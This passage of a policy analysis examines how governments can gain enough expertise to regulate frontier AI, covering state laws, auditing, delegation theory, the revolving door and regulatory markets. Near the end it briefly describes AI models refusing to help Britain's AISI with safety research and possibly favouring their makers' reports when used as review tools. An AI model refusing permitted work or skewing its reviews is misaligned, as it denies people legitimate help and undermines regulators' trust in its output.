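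The bill improves on the Illinois law. Auditors would point out where a framework was too vague to check, and say whether the company's redactions were legitimate and whether its public statements were consistent with their findings. Officials could read the unredacted report. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, and the state office would need enough expertise by mid-2028 to write the accreditation rules.

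Two members of Congress have released a draft "Great American AI Act" under which the federal government would license and oversee outside auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has passed a law requiring officials to study the idea. Developers would hire the auditors under the federal draft too, but a separate proposal would have a clearinghouse assign them.

Licensing reduces how much testing a government has to do, but the government still needs people who can recognise a bad audit. States could share that burden. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) suggests sending confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act allows its office to pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, so one state's specialists could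 examine what another had received.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy and announced a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. In November 2026, New York was still registering developers for a law due to take effect on 1 January.

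The three existing state laws list the same ten subjects in almost the same words, so a developer can largely use one framework for all of them. They differ mainly in reporting deadlines, fees, whistleblower rules and the Illinois audit. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". If all fifty states required different tests, compliance would certainly be expensive.

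Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must also designate any federal law, regulation or guidance with requirements substantially equivalent to or stricter than its own, which developers could then follow instead. To qualify, the federal requirements would have to include independent audits. The White House's secret voluntary framework is unlikely to qualify, because the order behind it covers only hacking and does not call for an audit.

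## When governments have written and enforced technical rules themselves

California, New York and Illinois have let AI developers set their own danger thresholds, and regulators of older industries have also relied on companies or private bodies for much of the substance of their rules. The Federal Reserve's 2009 stress test is the clearest exception. The table gives the time from the event that prompted reform to a law, rule or test whose content officials or legislators wrote themselves.

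| Case | Who wrote the operative content | In-house expertise at the time | Access to company information | Legal authority | Time from crisis to a government-written rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA set requirements; Boeing chose many of the tests | 24 engineers in the Boeing office | Broad on paper, but Boeing's files obscured the redesign | Strong | 21 months to a law, 5 years to its safety management rule | Tighter disclosure; Boeing again certifies finished aircraft |
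| Offshore drilling | American Petroleum Institute; Interior for equipment | Thin, with trouble recruiting engineers | Inspections and incident reports | Strong | 6 years to the blowout preventer rule | Industry text binding after 6 months; Interior's own rule revised as presidents changed |
| Banks | Banks; after 2008 the Fed, for the stress test | Over 150 specialists on the first test | Compulsory, later loan by loan | Strong | Under a year | Official models set part of each bank's capital |
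| Auditing | Accounting profession, then the PCAOB | New body in 2003, later well staffed | Compulsory | Strong | 22 years for the most basic standards | Regular inspections, with effects that are hard to measure |
| EU AI Act | Private committees; independent experts for the code | Over 125 AI Office staff, not all supervisors | Compulsory for general-purpose models | Strong | No crisis; no official specification yet | One standard cited; main high-risk duties postponed |
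| US federal AI tests | NSA and other agencies, in secret | Strong at the NSA, small at the Commerce Department's testing centre | Voluntary | No licensing power; export controls used in June 2026 | 4 months to a framework | Voluntary and unpublished |
| UK AI Security Institute | AISI for tests; nobody for pass marks | Over 100 technical staff | Voluntary; interrupted for 17 days | None | No rule yet | Companies fixed some faults; no frontier AI law |
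| US state AI laws | Developers | About ten posts proposed in California | Published plans and incident reports | Modest penalties | No crisis; no official thresholds yet | States can enforce companies' own plans |

It is harder to tell who wrote a rule than it appears from the table, because a legislature can pass a detailed rule whose content came from companies. The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 set import duties in exact numbers, but two legal scholars quoted in Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, say that Congress largely left the numbers to the industries, "which had a field day writing the statute".

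Legislators tend to write the details of a law themselves when they already know what they want. Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) examines 257 important American laws passed after the Second World War. Congress kept the most control over tax and budget bills and delegated the most in defence. In 1970 it left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide which pollution controls were the "best available", but in 1973 it raised Social Security benefits by a set 11 per cent. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that legislators weigh an agency's knowledge against the risk that it will pursue its own goals. An agency faces a similar choice when a company knows more than the agency does.

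### The cost of deferring and the cost of not knowing

A regulator who knows less than a company can either let the company decide and accept its bias, or decide alone and accept mistakes. The economist Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* started a large literature on this choice. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows the facts but wants a somewhat different decision, and cannot use payments to correct the agent's incentives.

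Suppose a government has to set a safety limit, and only the company knows the right limit, x. A higher number means a looser limit, and x is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 3. The company always wants a limit looser than x by an amount b. The harm from a wrong limit is the square of the error, so an error of 2 does four times as much harm as an error of 1.

If the government defers to the company, the error is always b and the loss is b². If it sets the rule without knowing x, its best choice is the middle of the range, and the average loss is the variance of x, which is 6²/12 = 3. It can also spend 1.5 on experts who cut that variance to 1, so that its spending and average loss total 2.5.

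| | b = 1.5, x from −3 to 3 | b = 2, x from −3 to 3 | b = 2, x from −6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to the company | 2.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Rule in ignorance | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Pay for expertise | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Defer, but cap how loose the limit can be | 1.5 | 2.22 | 3.11 |

Ignoring the cap, deference produces the smallest loss when b is 1.5. If a crisis shows that b is really 2, the loss from deference is 4, and expertise becomes the best choice. But a government may need years to build that expertise. Until then, a crude rule made in ignorance is better than continued deference, because its loss is 3 rather than 4.

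The answer changes if the technology is more complex and x can lie anywhere from −6 to 6. A government that knows nothing about x then faces a loss of 12. The last column assumes that spending 1.5 on experts still removes two-thirds of the variance, which leaves 4 and brings the total to 5.5. Deferring to the company again produces a smaller loss than hiring experts, even though the company is no more honest than before. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly finds that a principal choosing between delegating to an agent and asking the agent for advice should delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

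McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to regulators who can learn about an industry only by watching how it regulates itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the company wants, even if no one bribes or persuades the regulator.

### Capping the company's discretion

Governments can also defer to the company up to a cap, which in the example gives a lower average loss than any of the other choices. With b = 2 and x between −3 and 3, the best cap is 1. When x is below −1, which happens a third of the time, the company gets the limit it wants and the loss is 4. Otherwise it chooses the cap and the loss averages 1.33, so the overall average is 2.22. Basel III's output floor limits banks' own models in much the same way.

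To set the cap well, the government has to know the company's bias and how likely each value of x is. He and colleagues study a principal who knows the bias but not the likelihoods, and who wants to minimize the worst possible loss. For b = 2 and a range of −3 to 3, their result implies that full deference guarantees a loss of no more than 4, and that no fixed rule can guarantee less. The best rule that ignores the company's information could produce a loss as high as 9. Drawing the boundaries of the company's discretion at random would lower the worst average loss to about 3.5, but a regulator would struggle to justify a randomly drawn safety limit in court. A cautious government that knows very little may therefore have good reason to keep deferring to the company, although this would be hard to defend after a disaster.

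The case for expertise is stronger when more is at stake. If every error does four times as much harm, then with b = 1.5 the total loss is 9 under deference, 6 under the best cap and 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 with expertise, provided the experts cost no more than before. This may explain a pattern in *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American. Public bodies did more of the checking where outsiders could suffer serious harm, risks were uncertain and compliance was costly to verify. Uncertainty alone would favour deference in the example, but large potential harm can outweigh it. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether public auditors did a better job than private ones.

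### What the example leaves out

The company in the example wants a looser limit than the right one, but it still wants a stricter limit when the danger is greater. Some companies may want the weakest rule they can get, regardless of the danger. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, find that when the principal lets an agent like this choose from a range, the agent makes the same choice whatever the facts and so reveals nothing. The principal does better by letting the agent make a proposal and keeping the right to reject it.

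The European Commission has roughly a veto over harmonised standards. But Dessein finds that a principal who delegates a decision is usually worse off keeping a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Whether the Commission's veto helps therefore depends on how far the committees' interests differ from the public's, which is hard to judge because their drafts are secret.

McCarty finds that a company puts less work into regulating itself when the agency's goals differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. An AI developer, for example, may build a vaguer test for dangerous capabilities if it expects officials to use a precise one as the basis for a stricter rule.

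Companies can plan around a fixed rule, an advantage that the example ignores. Montagnes and Wolton's *Rule versus Discretion* identifies conditions under which that certainty is worth more than the flexibility of leaving decisions to an unbiased official. Anesi and Seidmann's *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2009) shows that the link between complexity and deference can also fail when the unknown has only a few possible values, such as "safe" and "dangerous".

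The most serious omission in the example is enforcement. The company obeys whatever limit the government picks, but real governments may be unable or unwilling to impose one.

### How the cases fit

The banks fit the example best. Supervisors accepted banks' estimates of risk when they had good reason to think that banks knew their borrowers and less reason to suspect a large bias. After the crisis, the government paid for its own expertise when the Fed built its own models, and the Basel Committee later agreed on a floor that limited how far supervisors would defer to banks' estimates. The FAA experimented with alternating weeks of inspections to try to find out how large Boeing's bias was before deferring to it again.

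Offshore drilling fits less well, because the blowout should have raised officials' estimate of the industry's bias, yet within six months they had adopted the industry's own text. One explanation is that drilling was so complex that officials who didn't understand it would have written a worse rule. Another is that the American Petroleum Institute had written the text years earlier as voluntary guidance, so the institute had less reason to weaken it than if the government had asked for a binding rule in 2010.

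Britain does not fit at all, because it paid for expertise without giving AISI the authority to issue a rule.

### Conditions that recur where governments did better

The best explanation for how quickly an agency wrote and enforced rules is whether it had already hired experts. Bank regulators in 2009 and the NSA in 2026 already had specialists. The Interior Department and the audit regulator had to find staff and rules at the same time, so they borrowed the rules. Gailmard, in *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, notes that a legislature can reduce an agency's advantage in knowledge by funding its own investigations before it delegates. Keeping experts depends partly on job security. Gailmard and Patty (2007) treat the civil service system as a foundation of American agencies' expertise, and argue that politicians benefit from it even though they did not create it for that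 reason.

Requiring companies to hand over data seems almost as important, provided that officials know what to ask for. The FAA could have demanded Boeing's detailed assumptions about the 737 MAX but did not realise what it was missing, while the Fed collects loan data in a standard format that makes unusual figures easy to spot. American drug regulation, which is not one of the eight cases, also supports the importance of compulsory data. A drug company has to produce evidence from trials before it can sell a new medicine, and Moss and Carpenter mention the field as one where the information that regulation produces overcomes the problem McCarty describes.

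Measurable outcomes also help. A bank's loan losses are sums of money, so the Fed can compare its forecasts with what happened, even if it has to wait for a recession. In Gujarat, a second engineer could repeat a pollution reading. The quality of an audit and the adequacy of human oversight of an AI system are much harder to measure. Hacking tests come closer to a measurable outcome, since a model either breaks into the target or does not.

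The evidence that slow-moving technology helps is weaker. The Fed could mostly reuse its 2025 models in 2026, while AISI's safety precautions became outdated as AI models improved. But auditing changes slowly, and the American audit regulator still took more than two decades to replace some of the profession's standards. Good rules last longer when a subject changes slowly, but agencies can also put off writing them. AI rules need frequent revision, which strengthens the case for keeping permanent staff rather than drafting the rules in one short effort.

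The Fed had advantages beyond these conditions. It does not depend on Congress for its annual budget, and in 2009 it could rely on the Treasury's promise of capital for banks. A regulator that finds a dangerous AI model may have no comparable support to offer a developer whose business depends on releasing the model.

### Whether expertise was the limit

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. The FAA had the formal authority to refuse the 737 MAX a certificate, but Boeing had much of the real authority because it knew how the new software worked. More knowledge inside the FAA could have given it more real authority, whereas AISI has plenty of knowledge but no formal authority.

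Changes within a single agency are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because fewer other factors vary. The offshore regulator tightened or loosened its rule on blowout preventers as the presidency changed hands, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash despite its own estimate of the risk. A lack of engineers does not explain either decision.

Research beyond these cases also finds a large role for politics. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that political appointees affected what regulators did, over and above the industry's influence. Carrigan counted 41 non-budget congressional hearings at which the offshore regulator's staff testified between 1996 and 2009. Only one dealt substantially with regulation, and it was mainly about drilling on land. There were 13 such hearings in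 2010 but three in 2012.

Congress was close to public opinion on this. In a Gallup poll in March 2010, before the blowout, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those with the opposite view by 15 percentage points. A year later the gap was 18 points. The disaster raised public concern about the environment for less than a year, but the government took six years to write its own rule on blowout preventers. Carrigan's figures also weaken the case that industry had captured the regulator, because voters and legislators, like the industry, wanted more drilling. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he also argued that the regulator's notorious misconduct, which included accepting gifts from industry, occurred largely in the office that collected revenue rather than among safety regulators.

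Some regulators may fail because they lack independence, especially when they have to promote an industry as well as police it. According to a Cato Institute review, Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* uses official performance scores for 144 federal agencies and finds that regulators with several missions scored 32 per cent lower on average than other regulators. However, the government was rating its own programmes, and Carrigan concluded that conflicting missions alone did not cause the offshore regulator's failure.

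Congress has sometimes preferred independence to expertise. The Defense Department knew which military bases it no longer needed, but from 1976 a requirement for environmental studies gave local opponents time to organise, and closures stopped for 12 years. In 1988 Congress let an independent commission draw up a list, which legislators could reject only as a whole. No more than half of the commission's staff were allowed to have worked for the department before. The commission recommended closing 86 bases, and Congress let the list stand.

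When a government seldom uses a power, it is hard to tell whether the power is weak or effective. Epstein and O'Halloran discuss research on why Congress seldom punishes agencies. Congress may have little control over them, or the threat of punishment may work so well that Congress rarely has to carry it out. The same uncertainty applies to AI. When OpenAI fixed weaknesses that AISI had reported, it may have been acting in its own interest or trying to avoid a British law. If it was trying to avoid a law, the possibility of legal authority influenced the company before that authority existed.

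A lack of expertise did limit some governments. Interior could hardly have written a good safety management rule itself in six months, and New York's legislators banned "unreasonable risk" without a test that could define it. Overall, governments seem to have acted when they had the political will and legal authority, and their expertise helped determine whether they could write the rule themselves or had to borrow one.

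That conclusion rests on a small, hand-picked sample. Five yes-or-no conditions (experts, data, a measurable outcome, a slow-changing technology and legal authority) can combine in 32 ways, but there are only eight cases. The Fed had most of these advantages, so we can't tell from its success which ones mattered. The AI cases are unfinished, and they overlap because New York and Illinois largely copied California.

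The four older cases all began with a disaster, so they make regulators look worse than they usually are. In a chapter summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*, Carrigan and Coglianese warn that critics and legislators typically blame regulation first after a disaster, and that reform is not always necessary. A fairer sample would include regulators that had few experts but oversaw industries that never had a disaster.

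## Which arrangements keep companies from writing the rules

Companies can influence a rule by drafting it, paying whoever checks them, hiring the officials who oversee them or holding data no one else has. An arrangement that blocks one of these routes often leaves the others open. For example, the PCAOB's levy stopped companies from withholding its funding but did not stop KPMG from recruiting the board's staff. The table covers five arrangements, with evidence from earlier cases.

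| Arrangement | What it prevents | Evidence | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central body assigns and pays auditors | Leniency to keep a client | False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent in Gujarat | About $1,300 per plant | Too few auditors to choose from |
| Compulsory levy | Companies starving the regulator of money | The PCAOB's budget reached about $400 million | Companies pay | The government cuts the budget |
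| The regulator's own model | Biased estimates by companies | Fed stress tests | Permanent specialist staff | One error affects every company |
| A fallback text written by officials | Delay or weak drafting by a private committee | None yet for AI in the EU | Staff to write and test it | Officials never write it |
| Independent drafters | Company employees deciding the wording | The EU code of practice | Experts' time | Drafters leave the limits to companies |

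All five need people who understand the technology, and AI companies want to employ the same people.

### Pay, fixed terms and secondments

The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at $195,200, and the scale for senior officials stops at $250,600. The median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood. It was published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. The Defense Department can already hire a limited number of experts outside the normal pay range, and the brief suggests letting other agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each on similar terms. Twenty people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, as much as Congress gave the Commerce Department's AI testing centre in total for fiscal 2026.

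Agencies can also hire people for fixed terms. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, plans to bring in cohorts of 1,000 technologists for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though expressing interest requires no commitment. Fixed-term hires bring current knowledge, but technical rules often take longer to write than their terms last. The PCAOB's quality control standard took seven years from first paper to planned start date, which would span four successive two-year cohorts.

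The part-time reserve that Salvador and colleagues propose would be the fastest source of help in a crisis. Its members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs, so an agency could be relying on people who still work for a developer. Secondments from universities, research centres and non-profits avoid this problem, provided that developers do not fund them. An agency could still borrow company engineers to explain how a system works, as long as the agency's own staff set the pass mark.

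### How officials behave before they leave for industry

The prospect of a better-paid job may influence officials long before they leave. The best studies of this "revolving door" seem to conflict on whether it makes officials lenient.

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide which inventions deserve patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical field, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

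Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. If an examiner normally approved 60 applications in 100, a future employer would have about 68 to 71 approved. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in their eventual employer's postcode, and may have seen those firms as possible employers too. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker inventions.

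Securities lawyers, by contrast, had been tougher in government if they later joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts. About 31 per cent of them left for private law firms. Joining a firm in the top quarter for SEC work, rather than one with a typical amount, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages in the lawyer's SEC cases and a greater chance that the lawyer had named the chief executive as a defendant.

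However, lawyers based in Washington who joined specialist firms had been more lenient on some measures, as had those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also could not examine the cases the SEC chose not to bring, where leniency would be easiest to hide.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi examined the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a summary for the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, the economists suggest that banks pay for knowledge of complicated rules. Regulators would then have a reason to make rules complicated rather than weak. The economists warn that their evidence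 is not conclusive, because they could compare departures with enforcement only by state and year.

These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the future employer wants. A firm that files patents benefits from a generous examiner. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who can win cases, and a tough enforcement record shows that they can. An AI tester who finds a serious flaw also demonstrates a skill that developers need. But an official who decides whether a developer's model passes has much the same incentive to be lenient as a patent examiner.

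An AI agency could therefore let testers move to industry fairly freely, put stricter limits on such moves by the officials who decide cases, and assign cases at random. A second reviewer would also help, but only with enough time to review each case properly. Supervisors at the patent office had to review examiners' decisions but mostly rubber-stamped them.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period restricts what officials may do for a company for some time after they leave government. Many federal restrictions apply only above a certain salary. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold. Some officials had apparently accepted lower pay to avoid the restrictions. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same pattern among congressional staff,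 who face a one-year ban on lobbying their former employers if they earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary. A restriction based on an official's role would be harder to avoid.

Critics worry that cooling-off periods discourage good people from joining the government. According to Drexel LeBow business school's summary of the Kalmenovitz study, tighter restrictions would reduce the federal labour supply by only 0.14 per cent. Removing all restrictions would make regulators almost 3 per cent more lenient and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs. These estimates may understate the recruitment problem for an AI agency, because the people it wants to hire have much better private offers than most federal employees.

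A survey of 6,430 directors and senior executives at large American companies found that 495 had come from government, more than a third of them within two years of leaving it. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that few or none came from the FAA. The survey would have missed an inspector who became an engineer at Boeing, so it is weak evidence about the technical staff who matter most for AI testing. The article argues that restrictions should vary by agency and by the job an official takes.

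### Assessors who do not need the developer's money

An agency that cannot hire enough experts could use outside ones, but their pay would need to not depend on pleasing developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. AI auditors would then be assigned and paid centrally, as auditors were in Gujarat.

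Voluntary membership is the weak point. A company with something to hide could stay out, and the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep its members happy. If five developers each paid $4 million a year, losing one would cut the budget by a fifth. A compulsory fee would remove that threat, but it would need an act of Congress.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that donors pool their money in a fund with an independent manager. Assessors would have to meet published criteria, such as good security and experience in finding flaws. Separating the donors from the manager makes it harder for a developer to punish a critical assessor, though donors could still stop contributing.

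Federally funded research centres avoid company money altogether. They are independent organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor, and their agreements restrict outside work. The Federation of American Scientists wants several of them, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to serve as assessors for the secret hacking tests under the June 2026 executive order. These centres already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts. Government officials would still make the final decision on each model.

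Adding an assessor takes time, which matters when the government has at most 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other partners. These centres also have other work, and Carnegie Mellon's group may already be short of analysts for Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. Because the government pays for the centres, they are better protected against pressure from developers than from the White House.

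The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a new laboratory for the Commerce Department. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that the laboratory could compete with industry for staff in ways an ordinary government office cannot. That would help with pay, but the department's existing testing centre would still need its own staff to judge the laboratory's work.

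### Outsiders and paid seats on standards committees

Some of the most useful checks on AI have come from people with no contract with the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how NIST, the parent agency of that testing centre, tested facial recognition programs for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. NIST had the expertise to do so, but did not start until after an outside audit called Gender Shades. It then found that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

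Outsiders who study companies' systems take a legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. A law protecting good-faith testing would cost the government little. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, and they usually cannot switch off the safeguards on a released one. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems in other fields, from toys to nursing homes, and found that all of them gave auditors access the public did not have.

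They also recommend a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which could help a small agency decide where to look. Complaints about American nursing homes, for example, predicted the results of later inspections. But people in poorer neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about some problems, so an agency that relied only on complaints would miss some of the harm.

Governments could also pay public-interest experts to work on technical standards. Ten full-time experts at €150,000 each would cost €1.5 million a year, compared with the €4.2 million the EU already gives four organisations for standards work of every kind. One official estimated that five people or fewer wrote the text on AI, so ten could make a difference, especially if they had votes. Nobody has tested this, and whoever chose the experts would gain influence over the standard.

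*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that a better balance of members would not solve the main problem. Governments can safely let engineers decide how to prevent steam boiler explosions, because everyone wants to prevent them, but Hadfield and Clark want officials who answer to voters to decide disputed questions such as bias.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, first published their alternative in 2019. Under their plan, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every AI developer has to hire one. That regulator writes detailed requirements, checks the developer and can impose penalties. The government checks the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

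Developers may switch between regulators, so regulators compete on price and efficiency. The licence is supposed to stop them from competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark argue that competition would also attract investment in new ways of testing AI. They think government engineers lack both the incentives and the support to invent them.

The plan's example is the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. A testing company could get a licence only if its methods gave "high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model for this purpose. A government panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise its answer as the technology changed.

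The most serious objection to the plan is that the panel has to write the substance of the rules. For self-driving cars, the government could set a maximum accident rate and count accidents. It cannot wait for biological attacks to happen and then count them, so it has to decide which tests are good enough. That requires almost the same expertise as writing the tests.

Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more in-house expertise and say their plan would reduce the problem but not remove it. An agency might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. It could also compare the regulators' results, and each regulator would have a reason to expose cheating by its rivals. This argument is stronger for hiring software, which many companies make, than for frontier models. Hadfield and Clark say a competitive market of regulators would be hard to sustain if only two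 or three companies developed a given kind of AI.

Letting developers choose their regulator is a further risk. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which car owners avoided emissions testing stations that failed vehicles. Private regulators would face the same pressure to be lenient unless the government was willing to revoke their licences, which would be hard if there were only a few regulators. Hadfield and Clark themselves use the FAA's oversight of Boeing as a warning of what happens when the government neglects its part.

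The private regulators would probably recruit from AI companies too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the board and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. A low cap could leave a regulator without the people it needs.

Setting the pass mark for a test gives a government limited control if the company writes the questions. Under a 2024 Chinese standard described by Hadfield and Clark, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. But the standard also tells developers to build the question banks, with at least 500 questions of each kind, so a developer could choose easy ones.

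Connecticut is trying something close to a regulatory market. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), the governor signed a law in June creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet objectives the state sets. The pilot could show whether private assessors find problems that developers missed, if Connecticut has someone who can check the assessors' work.

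### Loper Bright and Slaughter

Two decisions by the US Supreme Court make it harder for Congress to give such work to an expert agency and to protect that agency from politics. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, although they may consider the agency's views.

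Suppose a law requires tests for "dangerous capabilities" without defining them, and an agency decides that the term includes manipulating voters. If a developer sued, a judge would decide whether the agency had read the law correctly. If Congress had told the agency to list the capabilities and set a limit for each, the judge would mainly check that the agency had stayed within that power and given good reasons. Congress can therefore still delegate technical decisions, but it has to say so clearly. That takes skilled drafting, and Congress has less technical help with it since closing its own technology office.

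The second decision concerns who controls the agency. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the FTC, without cause. The ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect such officials from being fired without cause. Congress designed the FTC to have five members from both parties, but the National Law Review notes that it now has two, both from the president's party. It also notes that the ruling will affect dozens of agencies.

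Supporters of presidential control argue that voters can hold a president responsible for an agency's decisions but cannot vote out a commissioner. But a president with that control could dismiss the head of an AI agency for publishing an unwelcome test result. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. The Fed, which has done the most to write its own technical rules, therefore keeps a protection that Congress probably could not give to a new AI commission.

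The Federation of American Scientists uses the two decisions to argue for accredited private auditors. But a government official would still have to accredit them, and the president could pressure that official. The SEC's new leadership had replaced the PCAOB's board before the court ruled.

Congress could also protect technical work by requiring an agency to publish its test results on a fixed schedule and explain in writing any decision to overrule its staff. The *Slaughter* case was about commissioners, so it did not by itself end job protection for the engineers who work for them. It also rests on the separation of powers in the federal government, so it does not apply to state regulators such as New York's AI office.

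### AI tools made by the companies under review

A small agency might use AI to do some of the work it cannot hire people for. A model could compare a developer's new safety framework with the previous version, look for gaps in a test report or try thousands of ways to get round a safeguard. Hadfield and Clark think regulators will need AI to keep up with AI. But the best tools usually come from the companies the agency oversees, and Salvador and colleagues want the federal government to buy commercial AI faster.

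A government that uses a company's AI model to review companies' reports becomes dependent on that company in a new way. The model might rate its own maker's reports too favorably, even if nobody trained it to do so. The maker could change or withdraw the model during a dispute. The model might also refuse to help, as models often did when Britain's AISI asked them to work on safety research. And if the model runs on its maker's computers, confidential reports from rival companies could end up on them.

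The agency could test its tool for favouritism by planting errors in companies' reports. Suppose the tool finds 45 of 50 errors in reports from other companies but only 35 of 50 in reports from the company that made it. If the errors were equally hard to find, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about 1 in 100 such tests. The agency could then use a rival's model to check the maker's reports.

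Using two models helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 20 per cent of errors, both will miss only 4 per cent when their mistakes are independent, but 20 per cent when their mistakes are the same. Models that anyone can download avoid some of these problems, because an agency can run them on its own computers and the maker cannot withdraw them, but they are usually less capable than the best closed models.

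An agency can test its AI tools by planting errors in a safety report, though making those errors realistic takes someone who knows how a misleading report might look. AI tools can help ten experts do the work of many more, but an agency with no experts couldn't tell whether its tools worked. The tools also can't give an agency the right to see a company's model.

### What to prepare before a crisis

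Some of what an agency needs in a crisis takes too long to build once the crisis has begun. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* sets out a plan to expand the Commerce Department's testing centre, which would take more than 18 months to reach full capacity. It estimates set-up costs of $155 million to $275 million and running costs of $67 million to $155 million a year.

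A secure computing centre takes the longest to build. Some tests need a copy of the model, which a hostile government might try to steal. The centre could be small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its 2024 models. But it would need stronger security than existing data centres have. If the government waited until a crisis to start building, it would have to run its tests on the developer's premises or do without the most revealing ones.

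Other preparations cost less. The memo proposes emergency access protocols, agreed in advance between officials and developers. A useful protocol would specify how quickly a developer must hand over a model, whether officials get the final version and who can switch off its safeguards. Britain's arrangements proved uncertain on these points. An agency could also give outside experts security clearances before it needs them and rehearse an emergency test on a model already on sale.

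The *Congressional Briefing* from Fathom, a group that promotes independent AI verification, also argues for building up private assessors before a crisis. Fathom's members could benefit from that market, but the timing argument is sound. If a law suddenly required audits of every frontier developer, the few qualified firms could charge whatever they wanted and would have little time to train more auditors.

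The most valuable preparation may be a draft rule, with tests and pass marks, that officials try out on new models every year. Most drafts would never become law, and keeping them current would take scarce staff time. But a legislature with such a draft would not have to borrow a developer's procedure.

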